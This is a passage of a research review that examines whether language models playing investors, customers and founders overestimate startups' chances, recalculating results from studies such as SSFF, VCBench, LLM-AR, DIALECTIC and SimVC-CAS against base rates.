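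In both studies the simulated investors were more sober than real ones. But they knew the asset's true value, which makes it easier to stay sober, and a startup has no known value. They also traded existing stocks, and training text contains a lot of cautious advice about doing that, whereas venture capitalists make investments that usually fail in the hope that a few will be enormous successes.

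### Roles that pull towards the respectable choice

In *When Personas Override Payoffs*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested whether models assigned a role follow it or the incentives. Their game had four players: an industrialist who pollutes or produces cleanly, a government that regulates or doesn't, an activist who campaigns or stays quiet, and a citizen who buys green or cheap products. One model played all four in each game. The researchers used four small open-weight models and ran 53 scenarios five times each.

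They counted how often the players' choices formed a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium was for everyone to make the green choice in the environmental scenarios and the selfish choice in the economic ones. In one example, a trade embargo has made clean production impossible, and polluting is seven times as profitable.

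The table gives the share of games that reached an equilibrium when the players could see the payoffs of every combination.

| Model | Economic, with personas | Economic, without | Environmental, with personas | Environmental, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% | 98% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

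With personas, no model reached the selfish equilibrium, even when it was shown the payoffs. When the players had to infer the payoffs from the story, all four made the green choice in 28% to 58% of the economic games. One simulated industrialist listed the high short-term profits from polluting but chose clean production for its long-term benefits and for ethical reasons. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas bias models towards socially preferred outcomes.

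The last column complicates this because, without personas, Qwen2.5-32B did far better in the economic scenarios but far worse in the environmental ones. Removing the personas seems to have shifted the model towards selfish choices in general, including where they didn't bring the higher payoff. If the change had only made it follow the payoffs more closely, it should have done well in both kinds of scenario.

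Only the players without a persona were told to choose the best response to what the others would do, so some of the difference may come from that instruction rather than from the roles. The industrialist's persona also mentioned public scrutiny and the danger that scandals would bring harsh regulation, which are good reasons to produce cleanly. A player whose persona mentioned only profit might have polluted.

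Unlike optimism, a bias towards respectable choices would make a simulated investor overrate some opportunities and underrate others, so its average rating might look reasonable. For example, it might back a clean-energy startup despite poor figures and refuse a profitable maker of cheap plastic toys. The simulated Americans who preferred a more expensive green car fit this pattern. But none of the games involved investing in a company, and these small models are far behind the ones companies use today.

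### Would simulated customers buy?

Founders often need to answer the simpler question of whether anyone will buy their product. Among these studies, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison with real people. It uses 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans each saw one idea for a personal care product and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered as customers with the same age, income and other characteristics. This appears to be the comparison that the vendor FishDog described on its blog.

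People averaged 4.0, and most answered 4 or 5. When the models had to reply with a number, they usually chose 3 and almost never chose 1 or 5. So the simulated customers were less keen than the real ones, unlike the simulated users who claimed to finish every course. The simulated customers still ranked the products fairly well, with a correlation with people's ratings about 80% as high as a second group of people would have achieved.

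The researchers suspected that asking for a number caused the problem, so they let the models answer in words. A program compared the meaning of each answer with five reference statements, ranging from very unlikely to very likely to buy, and divided the answer among the five ratings by similarity. An answer such as "I'd probably buy it" might count mostly as a 4 and partly as a 5. With this method, GPT-4o's ratings were distributed much like people's, and its ranking of the products reached 90% of the possible correlation with theirs. It gave the less attractive products lower ratings than people did.

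The method doesn't settle whether the models are too optimistic, because the average depends partly on the reference statements, which Maier and colleagues adjusted by hand to suit these 57 surveys. Most of the researchers work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and two work for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes such products, so they have an interest in a cheap substitute for surveys. But the experiment does show that the same model's answers can seem lukewarm or enthusiastic depending on how it has to answer.

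In another run, the researchers had Gemini answer without giving it a customer's characteristics. Its average rating was 4.0, the same as people's, but the correlation between its ranking of the products and people's fell from 92% of the maximum possible to 50%. Its ratings had become more positive overall and depended less on the product. A founder who checked only the average would have picked this version, although it was much worse at telling good ideas from bad ones.

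Simulated customers whose personas included money problems were less likely to buy shampoo, as real ones were. GPT-4o reacted especially strongly to a description that included the words "in danger". Models can therefore give weight, sometimes too much, to a negative fact that bears directly on a decision. The surveys didn't cover earlier disappointment with a similar brand, which is a less obvious reason not to buy than being short of money.

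A model can match people's stated intentions without predicting sales. Maier and colleagues note that people tend to be too positive when surveyed about their intentions, so the models' lower ratings could be closer to what customers would do. The products were only ideas, so there were no sales figures to check.

Studies of prices have similarly mixed results. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reviews research by Brand and colleagues on what people would pay for laptop features. GPT-3.5's estimates were about three times the human figure for a built-in projector, but 64% to 90% of the human figures for storage and memory. The projector was the unusual feature, and if the model overvalues unusual features in general, startups that rely on it could overestimate what customers would pay for novel products. But this is a single feature and a very old model, and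 GPT-4o's estimates were similar to people's.

Tigre and Souto also cite a study by Kaiser and colleagues that found simulated answers much too positive, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.96. Very uniform answers may have inflated this figure, as they did for the simulated entrepreneurs.

A simulated average can be too high because the panel has the wrong mix of people or because the model gets their behavior wrong. Tigre and Souto call these the wrong "who" and the wrong "what". Suppose professionals make up 20% of a product's real market, and 30% of professionals and 10% of everyone else would buy it. Overall demand is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10, or 14%. If half the customers in a simulated panel are professionals, the estimate is 20%. If the model also adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of buying, the estimate rises to 30%.

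Weighting the professionals correctly lowers the figure to 24%, which is still 10 points too high. Only answers from real customers can reveal the remaining error. Reweighting can correct a surplus of professionals like the one Bian and colleagues found, but any error from flattery would remain.

The two kinds of error can also offset each other, or differ between groups of customers. Tigre and Souto compared real and simulated answers in a large dataset and found no failure on pricing questions for the sample as a whole, but the simulation fell short of their standard for particular groups and for tasks that tested behaviour. Marta sells only to small bakeries, so a simulation that is accurate for the average business could still be badly wrong about her customers.

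## Tests against the outcomes of real ventures

Some researchers have given models descriptions of real startups and compared the models' forecasts with what happened to the companies. These tests can show whether a model predicts too many successes, measured by the ratio of predicted to actual successes, and whether it ranks better ventures above worse ones. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

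In the first three tests described here, a company succeeds only if it becomes enormous, which usually means being worth more than $500 million. By that standard, Marta's bakery-software company would count as a failure even if it gave her a comfortable living for thirty years.

### A simulated analyst that approved most startups

*SSFF* (Wang, Ihlamur and Alican, 2024) introduces a system that imitates a team of venture capital analysts and compares it with plain GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The test set had 50 startups, 10 of which had succeeded. For each startup, the models received information about the founders and a company description of under 100 words.

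GPT-4o found all ten successes, a recall of 100%, but its precision was 21.28%, which means it predicted success for 47 of the 50 startups (10/47 = 21.28%). The reported accuracy of 26% confirms this, because the ten successes and the three startups it predicted would fail make 13 correct answers out of 50.

GPT-4o mini judged only 12 of the 50 startups correctly. Only ten startups succeeded, so at least 28 of its 38 errors were approvals of startups that failed, and it too was far too optimistic. The sample is small, but GPT-4o approved 37 of the 40 failures, which is too lopsided to be bad luck. The startups GPT-4o approved also succeeded barely more often than startups drawn at random from the set would have.

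The full system did better but still approved too many startups. It has separate agents for the market, the product and the founders, searches the web, and passes everything to a final decision-maker. With GPT-4o mini, it approved 33 startups, 3.3 times the 10 that succeeded. Nine of the 33 were successes, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 27.27%. With GPT-4o, it approved 43. Accuracy with GPT-4o mini rose from 24% to 50%, which Wang and colleagues describe as a 108% relative improvement. Rejecting all 50 startups would have been 80% accurate but would have missed every success.

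The system approved this many even though one of its prompts warns that many startups present themselves well but "the truth is that few will be successful". The same prompt casts the model as the chief analyst of a venture capital firm and tells it to stay critical. But one of the prompt's two worked examples ends in "Invest" and the other in "Hold", which could suggest that half of all startups deserve investment. Even the startup in the "Hold" example scores above 5 out of 10 for its market, product and founders.

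### A misleading table of success rates

Another of the system's prompts contains a table of success rates by type of founder. To make it, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade about 1,000 successful and 1,000 unsuccessful founders on a scale from level 1 (negligible experience) to level 5 (had already built or sold a very large company). Level 5 included 93 successful founders and 8 unsuccessful ones, so the table lists its success rate as 92%.

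That figure is right only if half of all founders succeed. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) puts the real share of such successes among early-stage startups at about 1.9%. At that rate, 190 of 10,000 startups would succeed and 9,810 would not. If level 5 founders lead 9.3% of the successes and 0.8% of the failures, as in the sample, they lead about 18 successes and 78 failures, a success rate of about 18%.

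The same calculation for every level, at the base rate of the test set and at the realistic one, gives the following.

| Founder level | Success rate in the prompt | If 20% of startups succeed | If 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 27% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 39% | 14% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 67% | 34% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% | 18% |

A model that relied on the table in the prompt would approve every founder at level 4 or 5. In the test set, where 20% of startups succeeded, level 4 founders should have had about a one in three chance of success. The table may therefore explain part of the system's excess, but it can't explain plain GPT-4o's.

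The table also understates the differences between founders. In the sample, where half the founders succeeded, level 5 founders succeeded 3.8 times as often as level 1 founders, but at a base rate of 1.9% they would succeed about 30 times as often. This comparison may be unreliable, because GPT-4 could have recognised some famous founders and graded them on what they achieved later.

Wang and colleagues also describe in detail one company that makes an app to help parents get children to sleep. Plain GPT-4o labeled it a "compelling investment opportunity". The full system gave the product 9 out of 10 and the market 8.5, but put the chance of success at 35% and recommended holding off. It had graded both founders as level 3, so the 35% may come from the 39% in the table. This estimate is more cautious than GPT-4o's assessment but still about 30 times the recalculated 1.2%. The $12.5 million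 the company had raised should improve its odds, though probably not by that much.

One part of the system overpredicted success much less. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, made its own prediction from 14 facts that a language model had extracted about each startup. On a sample with one success for every four failures, it had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 54.55%. Together, these figures imply that for every 10 successes and 40 failures, the forest predicted success for 6 of the successes and 6 of the failures, or 1.2 predicted successes for each actual one.

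Wang and colleagues gave the final decision-maker the forest's prediction, but told it in the prompt that the prediction "should not be your main evidence" because it was only about 65% accurate. Giving the prediction more weight might have prevented most of the over-approval, but this is uncertain because they don't say whether they tested the forest on the same 50 startups.

### Models that approved too few

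Two later tests gave models only the founder's background and nothing about the startup's product. *LLM-AR* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) used 6,000 American founders, 10% of them successful. It converted each founder's career into 52 numbers, such as a 3 for a doctorate, and then converted the numbers back into text for the models. Some of the numbers rated traits such as perseverance and risk tolerance. VCBench has 9,000 founders, 9% of them successful, and describes each one in a standard list of degrees and jobs, without names of people, companies or universities. In both tests, the information stops at the founding of the company.

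Neither paper reports how many successes the models predicted, but dividing recall by precision gives the ratio.

| Test | Model | Precision | Recall | Predicted successes ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSFF | GPT-4o | 21.3% | 100% | 4.7 |
| LLM-AR | o3-mini | 21.6% | 31.3% | 1.4 |
| | GPT-4o | 32.3% | 18.7% | 0.58 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0% | 15.2% | 0.49 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 49.5% | 8.0% | 0.16 |
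| VCBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 5.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 3.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 2.9 |
| | GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 0.56 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 0.34 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 0.22 |
| | o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 0.17 |
| | GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 0.08 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 0.05 |

Language models as a group do not consistently overestimate or underestimate how many startups will succeed. GPT-4o approved nearly everything in SSFF but predicted little more than half the actual number of successes in the other two tests. In VCBench, 810 of the 9,000 founders had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted success for about 4,400 of them, and GPT-5 for about 65.

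Newer models aren't consistently more cautious either. GPT-5 made very few picks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the same year, made far too many. All these models are now more than a year old.

The three tests also come from one circle of researchers, at the University of Oxford and the venture capital firm Vela Partners. The firm has an interest in showing that its systems improve on plain models, which gives it a reason to highlight the plain models' errors, but not to make their predictions look too optimistic in one test and too pessimistic in another.

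### Why GPT-4o's results differ so much

Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o trusted founders' claims too much. This fits the comparison, since only SSFF gave the models a description of the startup, and founders usually describe their startups flatteringly. They didn't test this explanation, but they could have rewritten the 50 descriptions in neutral language, with the facts unchanged, and counted how many startups GPT-4o still approved.

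Recognising the founders doesn't seem to explain the gap. VCBench hides founders' identities so that models can't rely on remembering which founders succeeded. It also tested two models on profiles that left out the founder's name but kept the names of employers and universities. A model with web search could identify 77% of a sample of successful founders from these profiles, compared with 15% from the final, anonymised profiles. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.44 on the identifiable profiles and 0.56 on the anonymised ones, while o3's was 0.40 and 0.17 respectively. Even with the identifying details, both models predicted fewer successes than there were.

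The wording of the question could matter more. None of the three papers includes the prompt used for the plain models. The published prompts for the SSFF system tell the model to predict whether a startup will be "Successful or Unsuccessful" without saying that success means a valuation above $500 million. A model that interpreted success as staying in business would be right to predict it for many more startups. If the plain GPT-4o prompt was equally vague, part of the ratio of 4.7 reflects a misunderstanding rather than optimism.

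DeepSeek-V3's results suggest that the format of the profile and the prompt can greatly affect how many successes a model predicts. Relative to the actual number, it predicted about ten times as many successes in LLM-AR as in VCBench, although the two tests have nearly the same definition of success and nearly the same base rate, and neither describes the product. One possible reason is that the profiles in LLM-AR explicitly describe a founder as, for example, perseverant, while in VCBench the model has to infer such traits from a list of jobs. The developers may also have updated the model between the tests.

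The share of successes in the test set also affects the ratio, but adjusting for it widens the gap. In VCBench, GPT-4o approved 16.2% of the successful founders and about 3.9% of the others. If it approved the same shares in a set with 20% successes, like the one in SSFF, its ratio would fall from 0.56 to 0.32, even further below the 4.7.

At a realistic base rate, however, GPT-4o would look too optimistic. If 190 of 10,000 startups succeeded, it would predict success for 31 of those 190 and for about 383 of the failures. Its 414 predicted successes would be 2.2 times the actual number. This ratio would rise from 0.34 to 1.3 for GPT-4o mini and from 5.5 to 25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but would reach only 0.23 for GPT-5. Five of the nine models would predict too many successes, up from three.

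This calculation assumes that a model judges each founder separately and doesn't adjust to the share of successes. A model told that only 1.9% succeed might approve fewer founders. The failures in VCBench are also clear, because it leaves out companies that raised substantial later funding but never became huge. A model would probably approve those companies more often than the clear failures, which would raise its ratio further.

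An investor who reads that GPT-4o is "too pessimistic" in VCBench should not compensate by investing more freely. The model approves few startups, but an even smaller share of real pitches succeeds.

### Picking well while predicting too many

If GPT-4o approved 414 of those 10,000 startups, about 7.4% of its picks would succeed. That is nearly four times the base rate, so the model would be useful for choosing startups even though it predicted more than twice as many successes as there were. VCBench reports that 5.6% of leading venture capital firms' investments at this stage become successes of this size. It warns that such comparisons with people are rough, since investors can choose only startups that they have found out about and whose founders they can persuade to take their money.

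The number of successes a model predicts can change even if its ranking doesn't, because the number depends on the cut-off for predicting success. For example, the system that LLM-AR is named after calculates each founder's probability of success and of failure, using rules that a language model has drawn from past successes and failures. It predicts success if the first probability is high enough and the second low enough. Chen and colleagues kept one set of rules and changed only these two cut-offs.

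| What the cut-offs favour | Precision | Recall | Predicted successes ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nearly every success | 12.5% | 92% | 7.4 |
| Precision and recall equally | 30.6% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Precision | 59.3% | 8% | 0.13 |
| Precision above almost everything | 100% | 2% | 0.02 |

With the same rules and the same probabilities, the system can look very optimistic or very cautious, depending on the cutoff for predicting success. A plain language model that answers "successful" or "unsuccessful" also has a cutoff, but nobody can see where it is. If the model approves too many startups, its estimates of their chances may be too high, or its cutoff may be too low. Asking it for a probability would help distinguish the two.

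Testing against real outcomes would also show whether the model ranks ventures well. In SSFF, the system's overall scores for successful and unsuccessful startups didn't differ significantly, but its stated probabilities did, so they carried some information the scores lacked.

### Forecasting live Kickstarter campaigns

A model's training data may include what became of an old startup, so its forecast about that startup is hard to trust. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided this problem by using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products in advance. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers published the predictions before the campaigns closed in November 2025.

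Nineteen models read anonymous summaries of crowdfunding projects, each about 500 words long. The summaries left out the money raised so far and any comments from backers. The prompt gave the model the role of an "expert crowdfunding analyst", showed it two projects, and asked it to analyse both and say which would raise more. Each model made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. The number of wins determined each project's rank.

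The table shows how closely the rankings matched the sums raised. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and guessing would average 0.

| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 and its closest variants | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Three investors with business-school training | 0.04 to 0.45 |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor. With only 30 projects, that lead could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the managers' combined ranking mixes the opinions of hundreds of people who each made only three comparisons, and the investors had to rank all 30 projects at once. On a second set of 26 projects, which Csaszar and colleagues didn't test people on, the models' correlations were slightly lower,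 and mostly the same models did well.

The models' success may not have required much insight into individual ventures. Kickstarter sorts technology projects into subcategories, and those under apps, software and web raised a median of $282, compared with $21,821 for the rest, which were mostly physical products. Ranking every project in the first group below every project in the second, with no other distinctions, gives a correlation of about 0.63 with the money raised, which is close to the best models and well above every human ranking.

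Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, and there is no evidence that the models used it. But a model trained on a lot of text about crowdfunding could well have learned that backers prefer gadgets to apps. That would help it rank Kickstarter projects, but not distinguish a good bakery-software company from a bad one.

Investors care more about finding the few big winners than about the whole ranking. Csaszar and colleagues calculated the money raised by each evaluator's top five projects as a share of the money raised by the actual top five. Several models reached more than 83%. The managers' combined ranking reached 85%, although it was poor overall, and the best investor reached 50%. Two projects, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, account for 78% of the money raised by the actual top five, so this measure depends mainly on whether an evaluator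 picked those two.

The tournament can't show whether the models were too optimistic. One project had to win each comparison, so the average project won half of its comparisons, whatever success rate the model would have predicted for the whole group. Only 11 of the 30 campaigns reached their funding goals. A model that predicted all 30 would succeed, which is 2.7 times the actual number, could still have come first.

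The researchers could have measured both abilities at once by asking how much each project would raise, or how likely it was to reach its goal. The answers would have given a ranking of the projects and a predicted number of successes to compare with the 11 that succeeded.

### Agreement with investors

Other studies compare models' rankings with investors' opinions instead of later outcomes. In an early example, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had GPT-3.5 score 138 business plans from a startup competition. The prompt described an experienced venture capitalist who had also written a textbook on investing. The model first listed each plan's pros and cons in ten areas, then named the two strongest and two weakest areas, and then gave scores from 0% to 100%.

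The average scores correlated with those of the competition's judges at 0.52. Agreement was highest on the financial plans, at 0.57, and lowest on how innovative the idea was, at 0.21. It was only 0.25 on the idea's investment potential, which is close to what an investor wants to know.

These correlations can't show whether GPT-3.5 was more generous than the judges. The similar score distributions in the paper's chart can't show this either, because Csaszar and colleagues had first rescaled both sets of scores to have the same average and spread. The paper doesn't give the original averages.

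It does give averages for people in a separate experiment, in which 250 Americans with investing experience read ten business plans that founders had submitted to a startup accelerator, a programme that funds and trains young companies. For the founders' own plans, they recommended acceptance 57% of the time and rated their likelihood of investing at 47 out of 100 on average. The accelerator had accepted five of these ten, so the 57% was only slightly generous. But it had accepted only 27 of all 309 applicants, and few investors put money into nearly half of the plans they read. A simulated investor who seems too keen might therefore be answering much as real investors do in surveys.

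The same experiment suggests that people trust founders' claims too. For each plan, GPT-3.5 wrote an alternative version using only the founder's description of the problem. Evaluators, who didn't know which version they were reading, recommended the model's versions for acceptance 5 percentage points more often. No customer interviews or product development went into those versions, so plausible writing was all that supported them. If GPT-4o approved startups because their descriptions sounded good, it made a mistake that experienced investors also make.

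Newer models can agree with people much more closely. *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* had language models score 600 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, using an established checklist for young ventures. GPT-4.1 mini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those of trained human evaluators, who agreed with one another at only 0.47 on average. Statistical models trained on the scores predicted with 85% accuracy whether a pitch won a deal. A deal shows that an investor liked the pitch, but it doesn't show whether the company later did well.

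### Changing the model's role

*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a simulated founder judges ventures differently from a simulated investor. It used 60 business models written by AI and 60 that people had entered in a competition. Language models from five developers, in roles such as founder, investor and industry expert, judged which business model in a pair was more likely to succeed.

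Single answers were unreliable because they often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two business models. According to *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent on the first set, choosing the same business model after the swap 80.9% of the time. On the second set, GPT-3.5 did so 29.9% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. Random choices would match half the time, so GPT-3.5's choice often depended more on a business model's position than on its content.

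Combining many answers cancelled out much of this. The combined ratings correlated at about 0.67 with human experts' ratings on both sets. Most of the gain came from the number of answers. Mixing different models, roles and prompts helped only modestly, so asking a simulated founder, investor and industry expert in turn may add little beyond asking one of them repeatedly. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on the order.

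The roles could differ in optimism even though mixing them brought little benefit, because each role only had to choose one business model from each pair. A simulated founder who expects every business model to succeed and a simulated investor who expects them all to fail will give identical answers if they prefer the same one in each pair. In the questionnaires that Obschonka and Fisch gave to ChatGPT, the entrepreneur role raised general optimism, but forced choices between ventures would hide such an effect. To look for it, a researcher could ask each role to estimate the probability of success for individual ventures whose outcomes are known, then compare each role's average estimate with the share that succeeded.

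## Prompt designs meant to correct the skew

The simplest corrections add a sentence or two to the prompt, and they haven't achieved much. Cho and Koshiyama lowered GPT-5.4's estimates with a warning about optimism but couldn't show that the lower estimates were more accurate. Requests for neutrality made little difference in Li and colleagues' simulations, and the SSFF system approved most startups even though one of its prompts stated that few succeed. More elaborate designs supply examples of failure, make the model argue against a venture, or base the persona on a real person's behaviour. Their developers tested them for accuracy or resemblance to people, and no published test seems to have measured optimism directly, although two of the accuracy tests also show how many successes the model predicted.

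### Rules learned from failed founders

A model that has seen too few failures could learn from a collection of them. In *Policy Induction*, Mu, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) had a model compare founders who had succeeded with founders who had failed and write rules for telling them apart. They call such a list of rules a policy and put it in the prompt that asks for predictions.

1. The model read about 20 successful and 20 failed founders and wrote a list of rules, which the researchers edited with expert advice.
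2. The researchers showed the model this list and one more founder, told it whether that founder had succeeded, and asked for a revised list of fewer than 20 lines.
3. They used the old and new lists to judge the training founders, and kept the list with the higher precision.
4. They repeated this with other founders. In a faster variant, the model revised the same list separately for each founder and then wrote a new one based on the best 10% of the results.
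5. For some founders, the model explained in one sentence why they had succeeded or failed, and the researchers used these explanations to improve the list.

The best list came from 120 successful and 120 failed founders. On this list, patents, audited revenue and recent press coverage count in a founder's favour, and holding several executive titles at once counts against them.

Mu and colleagues then tested GPT-4o mini on 1,000 failed and 100 successful founders. Success again meant passing $500 million in value or funding. The prompt told the model to act as a venture capital expert and answer with one word, "True" or "False".

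| Prompt | Founders approved | Successes among them | Precision | Recall | Predicted successes ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 387 | 53 | 13.7% | 53% | 3.9 |
| With the initial rules | 61 | 14 | 22.9% | 14% | 0.6 |
| With the best rules | 31 | 20 | 64.5% | 20% | 0.3 |

With the rules, the model went from approving far too many founders to approving too few. Most of the drop came from the initial rules, which cut approvals by more than 80%, but three quarters of the remaining approvals were still wrong. Refining the rules then halved the number of approvals and raised the number of correct ones from 14 to 20.

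The 64.5% is also one of the better results, as the precision of the best rules ranged from 20.5% to 65.2% across eight test sets of the same size. In total, the model predicted about 300 successes on these sets, of which about 120 were right, while the actual number was 800. On four sets with a more realistic 40 successes and 2,000 failures each, it predicted about 209 successes in total, compared with an actual 160. The same rules therefore predicted too few successes when 9% of founders succeeded and slightly too many when 2% did.

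Learning from failures may not have caused the improvement. Mu and colleagues selected rules by precision alone, which favours strict rules whether or not they come from failed founders. A stricter cut-off can raise precision without any better judgment, as LLM-AR showed. To isolate the effect of the failures, Mu and colleagues could have built another list from successful founders only and selected it the same way.

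The profiles may also have revealed some outcomes. They came from LinkedIn and the company database Crunchbase. Mu and colleagues removed names but don't mention removing events from after the company was founded, so a rule about press coverage could pick out founders who became famous because they had succeeded. This might also help explain why plain GPT-4o and o3 predicted more than twice the actual number of successes here but too few in VCBench, where the profiles stop at the founding.

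### Arguments for and against

A prompt can also make the model look for weaknesses in the venture it is judging. *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with GPT-5 mini. The system starts with four questions, about the company, team, product and market, and breaks them into more specific ones. It answers these from the startup's website, a database entry and web searches that exclude anything published after the investment decision.

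The model then writes five arguments for investing and five against. With separate prompts, it criticises each argument and rates it from 1 to 7 on 14 criteria, such as relevance and clarity. The model rewrites the arguments to improve their ratings, and the system drops the weakest. After two rounds, the system adds up the ratings of the four best arguments on each side and subtracts the total for the arguments against investing from the total for those in favour. The user decides how large the difference must be to justify an investment.

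Bae and colleagues tested the system on startups that five venture capital funds had considered in 2021. About a quarter of the startups had raised a substantial later round by September 2025. On the 130 startups set aside for the final test, the system scored 0.242 on a measure that roughly averages precision over all possible cut-offs. A random ranking would score about 0.25, so the ranking as a whole was no better than chance. The system had done better on the other 129 startups, but the researchers had used those to choose its settings.

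The method's precision was reportedly comparable to that of the funds' investors and of a plain prompt. The comparison with investors is weak because the funds had backed only six of the 259 startups, and two of those six succeeded. The comparison with the plain prompt is more informative because that prompt included the same answers about each startup and simply asked whether to invest. The arguments therefore brought no clear gain in precision.

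This was a test of accuracy only. Bae and colleagues don't report whether arguing made the model less hopeful, and the number of startups it approves depends on the user's cut-off. Several features of the design could let optimism through:

- None of the four starting questions asks about failed competitors. The one about the market asks for its size, its growth and the needs the company addresses.
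- The prompt for arguments against investing warns that "Lack of data is not a good contra argument." This prevents lazy objections, but it also means that a gap in a startup's history can't count against it.
- Each side ends up with four arguments, even if a company has one strength and ten serious flaws.
- The ratings reward persuasion, including emotional appeal. With three or more rounds of rewriting, the ratings continued to rise while the predictions got worse.

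### Investors who influence one another

In a real venture capital firm, doubts often come from colleagues. *Beyond Isolated Investor* (Liu, Pei et al., 2025) introduces SimVC-CAS, a system that simulates ten investors for each startup. The investors came from the startup's existing backers and people who had previously invested alongside them. Each persona listed a real investor's education, career and past investments.

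GPT-3.5 played each investor, analysed the startup and decided whether to invest. The simulated investors then read some of each other's analyses and could change their minds. A neural network trained on past joint investments determined which analyses each one read.

The test covered 2,507 startups, of which 533 raised more money within a year of their first funding. The system predicted success if at least one of the ten investors was willing to invest. Its recall was 74.1% and its precision 24.2%, so it predicted 3.1 times as many successes as there were.

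The "at least one" rule could produce this excess even with sceptical investors. Suppose each investor backs only 10% of startups, independently of the others. The chance that all ten decline is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of startups find at least one backer, which is close to the share that SimVC-CAS predicted would succeed. Its investors weren't independent, so each was probably willing to back more than 10%, but the ratio of 3.1 doesn't show that any of them was too optimistic.

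Liu and colleagues also compared different amounts of discussion. They ranked startups by how many of the ten investors would back them, and calculated how often each month's top ten succeeded. They measured fidelity by how often simulated investors made the same decision as the real ones, on a sample where guessing would be right half the time.

| Discussion | Success rate of the top ten | Agreement with real investors |
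|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 68% |
| Everyone reads everyone's analysis | 32.1% | 62% |
| The network chooses who reads whose | 37.5% | 71% |

Selective discussion among the simulated investors improved predictions slightly, but unrestricted discussion made them worse. Using several investors seems to have mattered more than letting them talk. With only one investor per startup, the predictions were worse than those of the same model without a persona.

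### Whether discussion spreads optimism

The results don't show whether discussion made the simulated investors more or less willing to invest. Liu and colleagues report that when the investors changed their minds, their explanations mentioned pressure from the majority in 59% of cases and new information in only 10%. When the change turned out to be right, the explanations mentioned the majority slightly less often and new information slightly more often.

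Other studies suggest that models conform. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 simulated viewers rated a film one after another, each seeing the average rating so far. The ratings stayed close to that average, and when the viewers had personas, the majority view dominated. The paper also describes an experiment in which groups with more connections between members agreed faster but were more likely to be confidently wrong. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that a geographical bias emerged when copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed stock portfolios over several rounds.

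None of these experiments measured optimism, but they suggest that discussion spreads whatever view is already common. If most simulated investors are too hopeful about Marta's bakery-software company, discussion will probably win over the doubters, and if most are too gloomy, it could lead them to reject a good company. Discussion can also correct mistakes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when one participant has the right answer, others adopt right answers more often than wrong ones. But it used exam-style questions, whose right answers are easier to recognise than the right odds for a startup.

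A researcher could easily measure the effect by recording each investor's odds before and after the discussion and having a comparison group reconsider alone. The comparison group matters because models may change their answers when merely asked to think again.

### Correcting the persona

The designs so far change how a model judges a venture, while *DPRF* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the simulated person more like a real one. The model starts with a rough persona and writes a text in character, such as an answer in an interview. A second prompt compares this text with what the real person wrote or said and lists differences in beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions and knowledge. A third rewrites the persona to reduce those differences, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. If the real Marta had told an interviewer about a bankruptcy and the simulated Marta hadn't mentioned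 it, the new persona should include it.

Yao and colleagues tried this with five models on debates, social media posts about depression and suicide, film reviews, and interviews with public figures from government and business. They measured how close the simulated text was in meaning to the real text, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.18 to 0.69 on posts about depression, but only from 0.43 to 0.49 on interviews, which most resemble how people use simulated founders. The four smaller models hardly improved on interviews, and some got worse.

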